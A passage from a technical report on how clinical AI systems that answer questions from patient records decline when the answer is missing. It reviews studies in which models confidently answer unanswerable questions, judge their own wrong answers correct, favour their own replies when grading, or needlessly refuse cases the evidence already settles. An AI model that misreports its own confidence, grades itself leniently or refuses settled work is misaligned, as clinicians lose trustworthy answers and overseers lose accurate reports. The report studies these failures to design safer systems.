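A threshold that gives a 5% false-answer rate on single notes will give a higher rate when the system searches several notes in turn. To keep the overall rate at 5% across 20 independent notes, the system could give a false answer on only about 1 note in 390. Across 400 notes, the limit is about 1 in 7,800.

Those figures are too strict if the notes overlap, so measuring the whole search directly is better. A hospital could run the search, with no threshold, on 200 questions whose answers are not in the patient's record, and keep the highest score from each search. Setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest of these 200 scores would let through ten false answers, or 5%. The true rate could still be from about 3% to 9%. Labelling these questions takes a lot of work because someone has to confirm that no note contains the answer.

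A threshold set on patients with short records may also be too lenient for those with long ones, because the highest of 400 note scores will tend to exceed the highest of 20. The records behind BRIE ranged from 102 to 9,319 notes. Passage retrieval keeps the number of passages constant, but a longer record contains more passages that are similar enough to be retrieved but don't answer the question.

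The share of questions with no answer also rises during the search. Suppose that of 1,000 questions, the current note answers 600, older notes answer 150 and nothing in the record answers the other 250. Once the system has answered the first 600 from the current note, 250 of the remaining 400 (63%) have no answer in the record, compared with 25% at the start. A score that corresponded to a 90% chance of being right at the start now corresponds to about a 64% chance, assuming all the errors were false answers. Answers from older notes may therefore need a stricter threshold than answers from the current one.

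Searching earlier notes works well only if scores from different notes are comparable. Clark and Gardner also tried giving each paragraph its own no-answer option in training. This helped when the model searched whole articles, but less than computing the training softmax over several paragraphs together. On single paragraphs, the joint method scored only slightly lower than ordinary training, with an F1 of 80.2% compared with 80.8%.

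### What happens when models see more text

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) measured false answers as models were given more patient history. They turned hospital data on 385 patients into invented conversations between patient and clinician over several visits. Their questions included 1,500 about laboratory results and drugs that the conversations never mentioned. The table compares four models given only the last visit with the same models given the full history.

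| Model | False answers, last visit | False answers, full history | Lab values right, last visit | Lab values right, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.7% | 29.9% | 16% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 30.2% | 15% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 9.3% | 13% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4% | 25.3% | 12% | 84% |

Every model gave false answers more often with the full history, but without it the models got most of the laboratory questions wrong. Retrieving the five visits that best matched the question was a slight compromise. The models then gave false answers 8% to 29% of the time and got 74% to 80% of the laboratory values right.

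The increase in false answers is probably smaller than the table shows, because the scoring program failed to recognize some wordy abstentions. With more lenient scoring, the average gap between the last visit and the full history shrank from 16 points to 9. The conversations also lack much of the repetition and ambiguity of real notes.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar pattern in general documents. Across the 35 open-weight models it tested, the rate of invented answers rose steeply with the length of the text. At 200,000 tokens, every model's rate was at least 10%.

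Letting a model search repeatedly seems to have a similar effect. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models general questions with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make more searches, up to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling.

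The models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document indicated that an unanswerable question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. Such signs are probably rare in patient notes too, since a doctor who leaves out the reason for a drug seldom writes that the reason is missing.

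Xie and colleagues used unanswerable questions that were about unknown facts, rested on false assumptions or were too vague. These differ from a question about a fact missing from one patient's record. But vague questions are common in clinical use, and among all but the very small models, search reduced abstention most on vague questions.

For most of the models, answering an unanswerable question also used more resources than any other outcome, because they kept searching. The questions that reach a turn limit are therefore likely to be unanswerable, so the instruction given at that limit should let the model report that it found no answer.

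### Old facts in new notes

The 2021 summary is a good source for why the man started warfarin but not for his current dose, which another clinic has since halved. For questions about current treatment, a system should treat an old note as evidence of what was true when it was written.

A note can contain information older than the note itself. Clinicians can copy text from one note into the next, and *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out that they sometimes copy things that change, such as symptoms and examination findings. If a doctor copied "warfarin 5 mg daily" from the 2021 summary into a 2024 note, a search that prefers recent notes would find the old dose with a newer date.

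Repetition does not confirm a fact either. Ten notes with the same line may all go back to one doctor's entry, so a system should group identical lines and count them once. It can then keep the dates of the line's first and last appearances. The first date is closer to when someone established the fact. The line may still be there on the last date because a doctor checked the fact again, or only because nobody deleted it.

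Another remedy is to condense the record before searching it. Cahoon and colleagues did this to write BRIE's questions, using a model to turn the notes into a list of facts and remove the duplicates. For 25 sampled patients, the text shrank from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000 on average.

However, condensing can lose the information needed to answer a question. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences linking a finding to a diagnosis into some of the conversations, then used software to condense the conversations. On 19 questions about these links, models using short summaries recovered none, and models using either of two systems that store extracted facts or notes recovered at most one. The condensed versions usually kept the laboratory result but lost its link to the diagnosis. Answering "Why does he take warfarin?" requires this kind of link, and a condensed record might list both warfarin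 and atrial fibrillation without connecting them.

Models did best on laboratory values when they used tables of events for each visit, but they also gave false answers to 34% to 56% of the unanswerable questions, more than with the full conversations. It may therefore be better for a system to use a condensed record to find the relevant notes, then answer from the original notes.

### When notes disagree

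A search that stops at the first confident answer can miss a newer note that contradicts it. This error caused some of Scout's wrong claims at Duke.

Searching the newest notes first does not always prevent the system from returning an outdated dose. Suppose a 2023 clinic letter in the man's record reads "halve warfarin and recheck INR in one week". The letter doesn't state a dose, so a model looking for one may give it a low score, and the system may then return "warfarin 5 mg daily" from 2021.

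For a question about current treatment, the system therefore needs a second search after it finds a candidate answer. It should check every later note for the same drug, including notes about stopping or changing it, and withhold the old answer if it finds a change it can't resolve. The second search takes more time, but it is used only to reject answers, so it doesn't add false ones as searching for new candidates does.

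Always trusting the newest note is also unsafe, because it may contain copied text. When preparing BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues told their model to keep both facts if two contradicted each other. A fallback search could likewise pass on both contradictory lines with their dates.

A model that reads a large amount of text at once may still fail to sort out such conflicts. Cahoon and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 about a patient's most recent bone marrow biopsy. After reading the recent notes, the model contradicted itself about whether there had been one. With passages retrieved by meaning, it found the latest report, which was normal. In another case, the same model read the recent notes and mixed up separate admissions for urinary infections, leaving out which bacterium had caused the latest infection.

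### Dating the evidence

A system that returns a line from an earlier note needs to record both the date of the note and the date of the event. The 2021 summary includes the line "started warfarin for atrial fibrillation", but the man may have started it years earlier.

In BRIE's fact-extraction step, Cahoon and colleagues instructed the model to convert phrases such as "last week" into a date, counting back from the date of the note. If the text gave no date for an event, the model used the note's date. This is a sensible default for new text, but it would date the copied warfarin dose to 2024. An undated fact should be labeled "undated", with the note's date stored separately.

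Models also have trouble identifying where their answers came from. *EHRNote-ChatQA* pairs each of 8,036 questions about a patient's discharge summaries with a second question about which note, date and section support the answer. The 24 models tested did worse on the second questions than on the first. Part of the difficulty comes from the format, because some wrong options contain all the right sections plus an irrelevant one.

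Software can avoid some of these errors by attaching the source to each passage before the model sees it. Cahoon and colleagues kept the note's title and time with every retrieved passage. An extractive system can do the same with each span, so the note's date comes from the record system and the model only has to work out the date of the event.

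## Letting the system decline

If neither the current note nor the older ones contain an answer, the system needs a way to decline to answer. Developers can tell the model to decline when unsure, list "not in the record" as a possible answer, train the model on questions without answers, or add a separate check that the evidence is sufficient. They can also combine these methods.

### Telling the model to decline

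The simplest way to let the system decline is to add a line to the prompt, such as "Answer only if the notes contain the answer." This takes almost no effort, but it depends on the model's ability to detect its own uncertainty.

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* tested such an instruction on real records. Hospitals report details of heart procedures to national registries on forms that trained staff, called abstractors, fill in from medical records. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer the simpler ones.

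The main phase used 232 questions from a registry of cardiac catheterizations, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. The researchers put these questions to the models for each of 25 patients at one hospital, leaving out any that did not apply to the patient, which gave 4,214 questions in total. The models read the notes, reports and data without any clean-up, although abstractors had chosen which types of document to supply for each question. In every prompt, the researchers instructed the model to answer when confident and decline when not. Two certified abstractors independently answered the same questions. They agreed on about 98% and settled the rest by discussion.

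The models declined only 43 questions, or 1%. Their overall accuracy, counting partial matches, was 89.6%. That leaves nearly 400 wrong answers, about nine for every question they declined.

The hardest question was why the patient had come for catheterization, which requires combining symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests and the doctor's account. The model answered it correctly for 3 of 25 patients (12%). The next hardest was when the patient arrived, because ambulance, triage and nursing notes can give different times. The model answered that correctly for 5 of 25 (20%). The detailed results imply that it never declined to answer either question.

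The instruction may have had some effect. The models declined to answer 0.2% of questions about drugs and events, the easiest type, and 4.9% of questions about timing, the hardest. On one question about planned bypass surgery, the model declined for 6 of 24 patients and answered correctly for 17 of the other 18. But accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest type to 62% on the hardest, so the models should have declined far more often.

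Some of these wrong answers are to questions that do have an answer in the record. For example, a patient's arrival time may appear several times, and the difficulty is choosing the right one. The study does not count how many questions had no answer in the record, so it mainly shows that the models seldom declined when they were likely to be wrong.

The researchers argue that the two hardest questions had clear answers, because otherwise the abstractors would have disagreed more. But those questions account for only 50 of the 4,214, so the abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still agreed on 98% overall. The study did not record agreement for each question.

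Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's abstractors also supplied the reference answers, so independent replication would be useful.

### Offering "not in the record" as an answer

A second method includes declining as one of the listed answers, or adds a field for whether the text contains the answer. Software can then reliably detect when the model declines. The method fails when the model chooses a more specific option that the evidence does not support.

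Researchers have tested this method on medical exam questions, which already come with a list of options. To build MedAbstain, the benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain*, researchers had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most informative fact from each question, then added an option to abstain. The prompt told models to select the correct answer and did not mention abstaining. Annotators reviewed 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11.

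Removing the most informative fact from a question hardly changed how often some models abstained. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4.1 never abstained, with or without the fact. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of the complete questions and 66% of the incomplete ones. GPT-4.1 still got about 65% of the incomplete questions right, so removing the fact does not always make a question unanswerable.

Worked examples had mixed effects. They raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 8% to 27% on incomplete questions and left it at about 6% on complete ones. However, only the examples for the incomplete questions included cases where abstaining was correct, so the difference may not reflect better judgment.

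*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option in 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose it between 16% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 19%. However, the change left the facts in each question intact, so a model that knew the missing answer could reasonably consider the information sufficient. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

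In a separate test where the right option was available, adding warnings to the prompt, such as a note that clinical details might be incomplete, barely changed accuracy or stated confidence. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence only from 81% to 80%.

In a more recent test, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 162 questions that nobody could answer, mixed in with ordinary ones. The unanswerable questions included 100 about an organ that does not exist. In this test, run in September 2026, the model chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 14 of the 162 (8.6%), although it got 95% of the ordinary questions right. It did better when the right choice was "None of the above", which it selected 74% of the time.

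The prompt did not warn GPT-6 Sol that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. They did not test whether a warning would help GPT-6 Sol.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the patient's case description from 100 exam questions and gave them to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The prompt warned that the options might include one for insufficient information, but the models still chose a specific answer for 10% to 20% of the questions.

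| Test | What was missing | How the model could decline | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing When to Abstain*, Qwen models | The most informative fact | An added option | 13% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues, five models | The right option | An added option | 16% to 38% |
| Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, GPT-6 Sol | Any possible answer | A listed option, without a warning | 9% |
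| Afrasyab, four models | The case description | An added option, with a warning | 80% to 90% |

The models and questions differ, so the warning may explain only part of the gap between the last row and the others. The GPT-4o result is better evidence for warnings because it comes from testing the same model on the same questions.

### How far exam results apply to record search

Exam results probably aren't a good estimate of how often a system will decline when it searches a record. A model can often use general medical knowledge to answer an exam question that is missing a detail, but it can't use that knowledge to work out a particular patient's warfarin dose. A record system can also require the model to quote its evidence. The models Sinha and McDonald tested on radiology reports had to do this, and declined 74% to 88% of the unanswerable questions.

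Declining may also be easier on exams in one respect, because each question offers only a few wrong options, while a long record can contain dozens of passages that almost answer the question.

Another of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's tests is closer to record search, because the model had to read a text. It received a research question and a study's abstract with the conclusions removed, and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 14 of the 55 abstracts that experts had labelled inconclusive, so the weakness is not limited to questions answered from memory. But inconclusive evidence differs from a missing fact, and the labels are debatable, since a single expert matched them only 78% of the time.

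The exam results suggest that a model's accuracy on answerable questions is a poor predictor of how well it declines to answer the others. They also suggest that a hospital should tell the model explicitly that some questions have no answer.

### Unanswerable questions about a database

The database tool in *M3*, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20B, answered 93 of 100 answerable questions correctly but failed to decline 31 of 100 unanswerable ones. The paper sorts these failures by cause.

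In 12 of these cases, the model ran a valid query and then mislabelled the result. When asked for patients' invoice numbers, which the database does not contain, it returned the identifiers of billing events and called them invoice numbers. In another 15, the model answered from general knowledge, for example by listing the side effects of propofol, an anaesthetic. The other four included requests for clarification, which a clinician might welcome.

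These failures need different remedies. Requiring every answer to come from a query would prevent answers from general knowledge but not mislabelled answers, which contain real data. The tool displays its query, so a database expert could spot the wrong column, but many clinicians could not. The researchers suggest adding a step that detects ambiguous questions before the model writes a query. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 only on the answerable questions, of which it got 94 right, so the study does not show whether a stronger model would decline more reliably.

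### Training on unanswerable questions

The third method is to train the model on questions labelled as having no answer. A language model learns to decline to answer them, much as an extractive model learns to raise its no-answer score.

How well a model learns to decline depends heavily on its training examples. Pairing questions with random notes probably teaches it little about notes that almost answer the question. Soni and colleagues' emrQA model learned to decline nearly everything. Terven and colleagues found only inconsistent gains, even with a newer model.

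*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* proposes using agreement between abstractors to guide training, but does not test this. When abstractors agree on an answer, training would push the model to read more carefully and reconcile the documents. When they disagree, training would teach the model to spread its probability over the defensible answers.

The same approach could supply realistic unanswerable questions. If two abstractors independently report that a record lacks a fact, a developer could use a question about that fact to teach the model to decline. This would avoid the artificial clues that deleting passages can leave, but it would require many records that two people had each read in full.

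### When an incomplete record is enough

A system that declined whenever information was missing would also make mistakes. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, argue that a judgment is often still possible with incomplete information, and that declining needlessly can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests.

Their examples include CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for a previous stroke or a transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage often called a mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Consider a 67-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, who gets no points for age:

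| What her record says | Possible total | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| She had a stroke; nothing about the other conditions | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| No stroke or mini-stroke, heart failure or high blood pressure; nothing about diabetes | 0 to 1 | No |
| Nothing about any of these conditions | 0 to 5 | Cannot tell |

As with the HEART score for chest pain, the system should answer if the whole range of possible scores falls on one side of the cut-off. In the first two rows, the record is enough to determine her risk category but not her exact score, so the system should answer "Is she at high risk?" and decline "What is her score?"

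Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases based on 16 such scores and tested eight models, each only on the scores it could explain correctly. The models were nearly perfect on complete cases. With a plain prompt, they were right on 80% to 100% of the incomplete cases where the available information still settled the category. When it did not, they correctly said so only 11% to 64% of the time.

Answering too soon was the more common error. When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors came from filling a gap with a plausible value, usually by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. Another 18 came from treating missing information as reason enough not to answer. For example, GPT-5.2 would not say whether a newborn's Apgar score, a check of a baby's condition at birth, was normal because the case did not describe muscle tone. The known signs already added up to 7, the minimum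 for a normal score, and muscle tone could only have raised the total.

The researchers also tried a prompt that urged the model to decline if unsure and said that the user would be imprisoned and fined for its mistakes. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, this helped six of the eight models recognize unsettled cases but made four less accurate on settled ones. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73% to 86% on unsettled cases and fell from 81% to 62% on settled ones.

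Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing one error always increases the other. Their results do not fully support this, since Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50% to 67% on unsettled cases and stayed at 100% on settled ones. Each model saw at most 32 cases of each kind, so small changes may be due to chance.

The argument applies mainly to judgments that combine several facts. If a clinician asks for a dose, a date or the reason for a drug and the record doesn't contain it, the system should decline, because the missing fact is the answer. For a standard risk score, ordinary software can calculate the range of possible scores, so the model only has to find the individual facts.

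### Checking the evidence before answering

The fourth method decides whether to answer in a separate step. After the search, the system uses a second prompt to have a model judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. The system answers only if this check passes. If the search for why the man takes warfarin found only "Warfarin held for drainage", the check should fail.

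*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) shows one way to word such a check. It uses a scale from 0 to 5 for whether the transcript of a patient's visit contains a fact, "not whether a clinician could guess it". A question about which drug the patient was told to continue scores 5. A question about last year's colonoscopy result scores 2, because the answer would usually be in outside records.

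This scale partly measures what a visit usually contains, which could mislead a system that answers from medical records. Discharge summaries usually name the discharge antibiotic, but a particular summary may not. A safer check would require the system to quote the exact words that answer the question.

Asking for those words may also avoid "omission blindness." *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this weakness in models that review AI-written clinical notes, which verify what a note contains but overlook what it lacks. To answer "Which words say why he takes warfarin?", the model has to look for specific text rather than notice an absence, as it would if asked "Is anything missing?"

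The checker must still accept clinical shorthand. The reviewing instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* list abbreviations such as NKDA ("no known drug allergies") as normal. If a checker required the word "penicillin", it would reject NKDA as an answer to a question about penicillin allergy, and the system would wrongly decline to answer.

A model may be poor at checking its own answers. Watanabe and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer in a new session and asked whether it was correct. OpenAI's o3-pro labeled all 32 of its plain-prompt answers to the unsettled cases correct, although only 11 were. A checker that sees the evidence before any answer exists might do better, but Watanabe and colleagues did not test this. Using a different model may also help, since Sinha and McDonald reduced false answers by requiring agreement between models.

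Every check will also reject some good answers. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, 250 of them unanswerable, and gives 50 false answers and 675 answers to answerable questions. A checker that catches 60% of the false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would remove 30 and withhold about 34, respectively. If the checker tended to make the same mistakes as the first model and caught only 20% of the false answers, it would remove 10 of them and still withhold about 34 of the other answers.

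### Why the choice of judge matters

When a system replies in prose, researchers often use another language model to judge whether the reply acknowledges that information is missing.

Afrasyab tested how much a model's safety score depends on which model judges it. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations, collected replies from four models, and had the same four models judge whether each reply handled the missing text appropriately. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three models put the figure at 30% on average. Scoring each model only with judges from other companies moved GPT-5.5 from second safest to third, and Claude Opus 4.8 remained the safest.

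Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, but with only 50 conversations this could be due to chance.

The four model judges were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In a sample of 50 replies, each judge approved between 66% and 84%, while one clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had approved. But the clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, so neither is a perfect standard.

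The sample came from 33 conversations shortened by crude deletions. By Afrasyab's own review, 24 of them broke off in the middle of a word, which may have alerted the models that something was missing, and 14 still contained enough information to answer the question.

A hospital comparing two systems should use the same judge for both, preferably one from a company that supplied neither system. The sample of replies that clinicians check should include some that the judge approved.

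## What to show the clinician when there is no supported answer

A system that declines to answer still has to display a message, and the clinician can misread it. If she takes "no allergy found" to mean that the patient has no allergy, declining to answer can do the same harm as a false answer.

### Five possible displays

| Display | What she may wrongly infer | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
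| A bare refusal: "Unable to answer" | The record contains nothing on the subject | A full search by hand |
| "Not found", with the notes and dates searched | The search can't have missed anything | A few seconds to read, then a search of whatever is left |
| A near miss, labelled as a lead | The lead is the answer | Opening one note |
| Several ranked candidates | One of them must be right | Reading and comparing them all |
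| A handover to a person | Someone is already dealing with it | Minutes to days, plus the other person's time |

A bare refusal is easy to build, but the clinician still has to search the record herself. The stroke summaries that Lanz and colleagues studied averaged more than 2,000 words, while the text needed to answer a question averaged about four words.

**Listing the notes and dates searched** shows her where to look next, since systems often search only part of the record. Between May and July 2026, Duke's developers replaced Scout's option to search a patient's full history with a two-year window, partly to save money. According to Yeh and colleagues, the median task cost $1.51 with the full history and $0.13 with a 30-day window. Users can still search further back by entering dates. In March 2025, a two-year window would have missed the man's 2021 summary, which gives the reason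 for his warfarin. Scout's median response time was 40 seconds, but one task in ten took more than two and a half minutes, so a clinician may not search again unless the message gives her a reason to.

**A labelled near miss** can show the clinician a good answer that the system ranked second behind declining, as happened in Wen and colleagues' study. Similarly, ChatEHR's instructions let the model add "medically related findings" about the same patient after explaining that the information is missing. Shah and colleagues chose these instructions from three versions by having a physician score 150 responses to questions about diagnosis, interpretation and management. They don't mention any questions that the records could not answer, so the test provides little evidence that related findings help when the system declines.

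**Ranked candidates** are useful when the record contains several competing answers, such as different times for a patient's arrival at the hospital. They are a poor choice when the record may contain no answer, because a list of five old warfarin doses suggests that one of them is current.

**A handover** makes sense when nobody wrote the fact down. Only the man or his family can say whether he could climb stairs before he fell ill. But questions take up people's time, so it helps to ask only the ones that matter. Vera Zúñiga's risk-score program asked only about findings that could change the patient's risk category, and averaged 0.92 questions per patient. A version that asked about every missing finding averaged 1.78 and was no more accurate. Ordinary software usually can't work out which facts matter to a clinician's decision, so the clinician should choose whether to send the question.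 Until she sends it, the screen should make clear that nobody has received it.

A reasonable default is to show "not found", list the notes and dates searched, and offer a button to search further back. The system could require a second click to show any passage that nearly answers the question, along with its date and source.

### Wordings for the man on warfarin

Some natural ways of saying that no answer was found are dangerous. In medicine, an "indication" is a reason to give a treatment, so "No indication for warfarin found" could persuade a hurried doctor to stop the drug.

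| Question | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Why does he take warfarin? | "No indication for warfarin found." | "Reason for warfarin not found in the 14 March 2025 discharge summary. Older notes not searched." |
| Is he allergic to penicillin? | "No penicillin allergy." | "No statement about penicillin allergy found in notes from 2019 to 2025. He may still be allergic. Allergy list not searched." |
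| Has he reacted to contrast dye? | "No reactions." | "No contrast reaction found in notes from March 2023 to March 2025. Earlier notes not searched." |
| What dose of warfarin does he take? | "5 mg daily (low confidence)" | "Current dose not found. Possibly out of date: 'warfarin 5 mg daily' (2021 summary). A 2023 clinic letter reads 'halve warfarin'." |
| Has he injected drugs? | "Not found." | "'No history of injection drug use' (discharge summary, 14 March 2025)" |

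The contrast question shows why the dates matter, because the man's reaction is in a 2019 radiology note. The last row has an answer, the recorded negative, and the system should quote it.

Even if a search of every note finds no allergy, that doesn't justify saying "the patient has no allergy", because a search can miss facts, as it often did in Cahoon and colleagues' tests.

A search that breaks down needs its own message, such as "Search did not finish". If a system catches the failure but displays "not found", the clinician will assume that it completed the search. In May 2026, Duke's developers discovered that one of Scout's search components could fail partway through a task, leaving the system with no evidence when it wrote its answer. The existing check could miss this failure, so they moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

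Sometimes nobody reads the message. Shah Lab reports that 60% of ChatEHR's use comes through software connections that automate routine tasks. Programs that use these connections need to store "not found" and "no" as separate values.

### How clinicians respond when software defers

Designers often assume that clinicians who get no answer will decide as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

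Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, an AI model estimated how likely each condition was. The researchers chose half of these cases to include at least one potentially harmful estimate, nearly always a wrong one. One group of clinicians saw all the estimates. For the other group, the software replaced the harmful ones with "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions with harmful estimates.

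| | No AI | Harmful estimate shown | Message shown instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates stopped the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians omitted needed treatments about as often when they saw the message as when they saw the harmful estimates, and significantly more often than without AI.

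Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. All of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a single explanation before first use may not be enough. Alternatively, the conditions with visible estimates may have come to mind more easily.

A system that answers only part of a question can mislead the clinician. If she asks about a patient's drugs and allergies and gets only a list of drugs, she may assume that he has no allergies. The system should put "Allergies: not found in these notes" where the allergies would have been listed.

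Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group included more physicians. Still, new users may need practice with refusals. In the interview study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Someone who expects software always to give an answer could easily misread a refusal.

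The experiment has three limits. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The study had no group in which estimates were withheld and no message was shown, so it can't separate the effect of the message's wording from the effect of seeing the remaining estimates. The clinicians also had the relevant facts in front of them, whereas a clinician searching a record is missing a fact.

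### Whether to show an uncertain guess

The most direct evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people online to judge whether wildlife camera photos contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photos that an AI model had been too uncertain to classify, and the model's best guess was right for half of them.

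With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Adding the model's guess to that message removed most of the gain, bringing accuracy down to about 59% (inferred from the published averages). When participants saw a wrong guess without the deferral message, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

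This is a reason not to put a near miss on the main screen, but the study is only loosely comparable to using medical records. Its participants could not check the model's guess, whereas a clinician can open the source of a line from a patient's notes. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that the pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts.

### When warnings appear too often

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings that appear too often. Neither experiment could detect it, because each took participants less than an hour. Accuracy warnings raised physicians' scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial, but such warnings may lose their effect after a month on a ward.

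Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, show how quickly the number of warnings can grow. They studied a chat tool built into the record system of an academic medical center and trained a model to predict which responses users would reject with a thumbs-down, based on the wording of the query, the user's role and department, and the language model in use. They tested it on 427 later responses, 168 of which users had rejected. The number of responses the model flagged depended heavily on the cut-off.

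| Cut-off | Responses flagged | Flagged responses that users rejected | Rejected responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 (88%) | 146 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 (52%) | 30 |
| Lenient | 415 | 167 (40%) | 1 |

Unell and colleagues suggest a lenient cut-off for warnings, because an unnecessary flag does less harm than a withheld response. But the most lenient cut-off would flag 97% of responses. Users rejected 40% of the flagged responses and 39% of all responses, so the flag would give clinicians almost no information, and they would probably stop reading it.

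The same could happen to a long "not found" message, because a system that declines a third or more of all questions will display it many times a day. The message should therefore be short, with cautions such as "He may still be allergic" only where a wrong inference would be dangerous.

### Checks once the system is in use

User feedback alone is not enough to monitor errors, because a clinician who believes a false answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. Unell and colleagues' tool logged 74,729 interactions in about seven months, and users rated only 1.6% of them. Ratings also varied by role. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 responses they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40.

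Stanford and Duke have published accounts of how they monitor their tools. Shah and colleagues at Stanford sampled 10% of ChatEHR conversations over nearly three months and used software to look for unsupported claims, but only in summaries. They also recommend tracking how often users open source documents, in case people stop checking as they get used to the tool. Duke logs each use of a saved prompt with its response, citations and any feedback, so staff can find affected users when they discover a defect. Neither paper's main text reports how often the system declined to answer or what users did next.

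A hospital should log every abstention with the type of question, the notes and dates searched, and what the clinician did next. If she opened a note and found the answer, the system abstained when it should have answered. If she got an answer by widening the dates, the default window may be too short. If she did nothing, she may have lost interest or taken the refusal as a "no", so reviewers should look closely at these cases when the question was about an allergy or a past reaction.

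Clinicians also need to review random samples of answers and refusals to measure both error rates. Suppose a system gives 683 answers and 317 refusals in a week, and clinicians review 100 of each. They find 4 answers to questions that the searched text doesn't answer, and 30 refusals of questions that it does. At those rates, the whole week would include about 27 false answers, 656 answers to answerable questions, 95 mistaken refusals and 222 correct ones.

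False-answer rate = 27 / (27 + 222) = 11%

Over-abstention rate = 95 / (95 + 656) = 13%

With one week's sample, the false-answer rate could be anywhere from 5% to 23%, allowing only for sampling error in the reviewed answers. Four such weeks would narrow the range to about 7% to 16%. Estimating separate rates for question types such as drug doses, allergies and dates would take still more reviews, so it makes sense to sample the most dangerous types more heavily.

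Random samples can't show whether the system or the questions caused a change in error rates. To find out, the hospital can rerun a fixed test set. Stanford does this for its automated tasks whenever a language model changes, and it periodically extracts the same patients' data again to catch faults in the data supply. Fixed questions can become outdated, but they can be replaced. Cahoon and colleagues used their question generator to rebuild their benchmark from admissions two years later, without further work by clinicians, and the new version was about as hard as the original. A hospital using this method would still have to add unanswerable questions.

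### Deciding in advance when to withdraw it

It is easier to agree on limits before launch than after clinicians have come to rely on the tool. These are examples, for a hospital that will tolerate unsupported text in at most 5% of displayed answers:

| What reviewers or logs show | Action |
|---|---|
| One false answer that could have caused serious harm | Stop answering that type of question until someone finds the cause |
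| More than 5% of sampled answers unsupported | Investigate and review a larger sample |
| The whole 95% confidence interval is above 5% (for example, 32 of 400 answers, or 6% to 11%) | Withdraw answers for the affected types of question, or for all questions |
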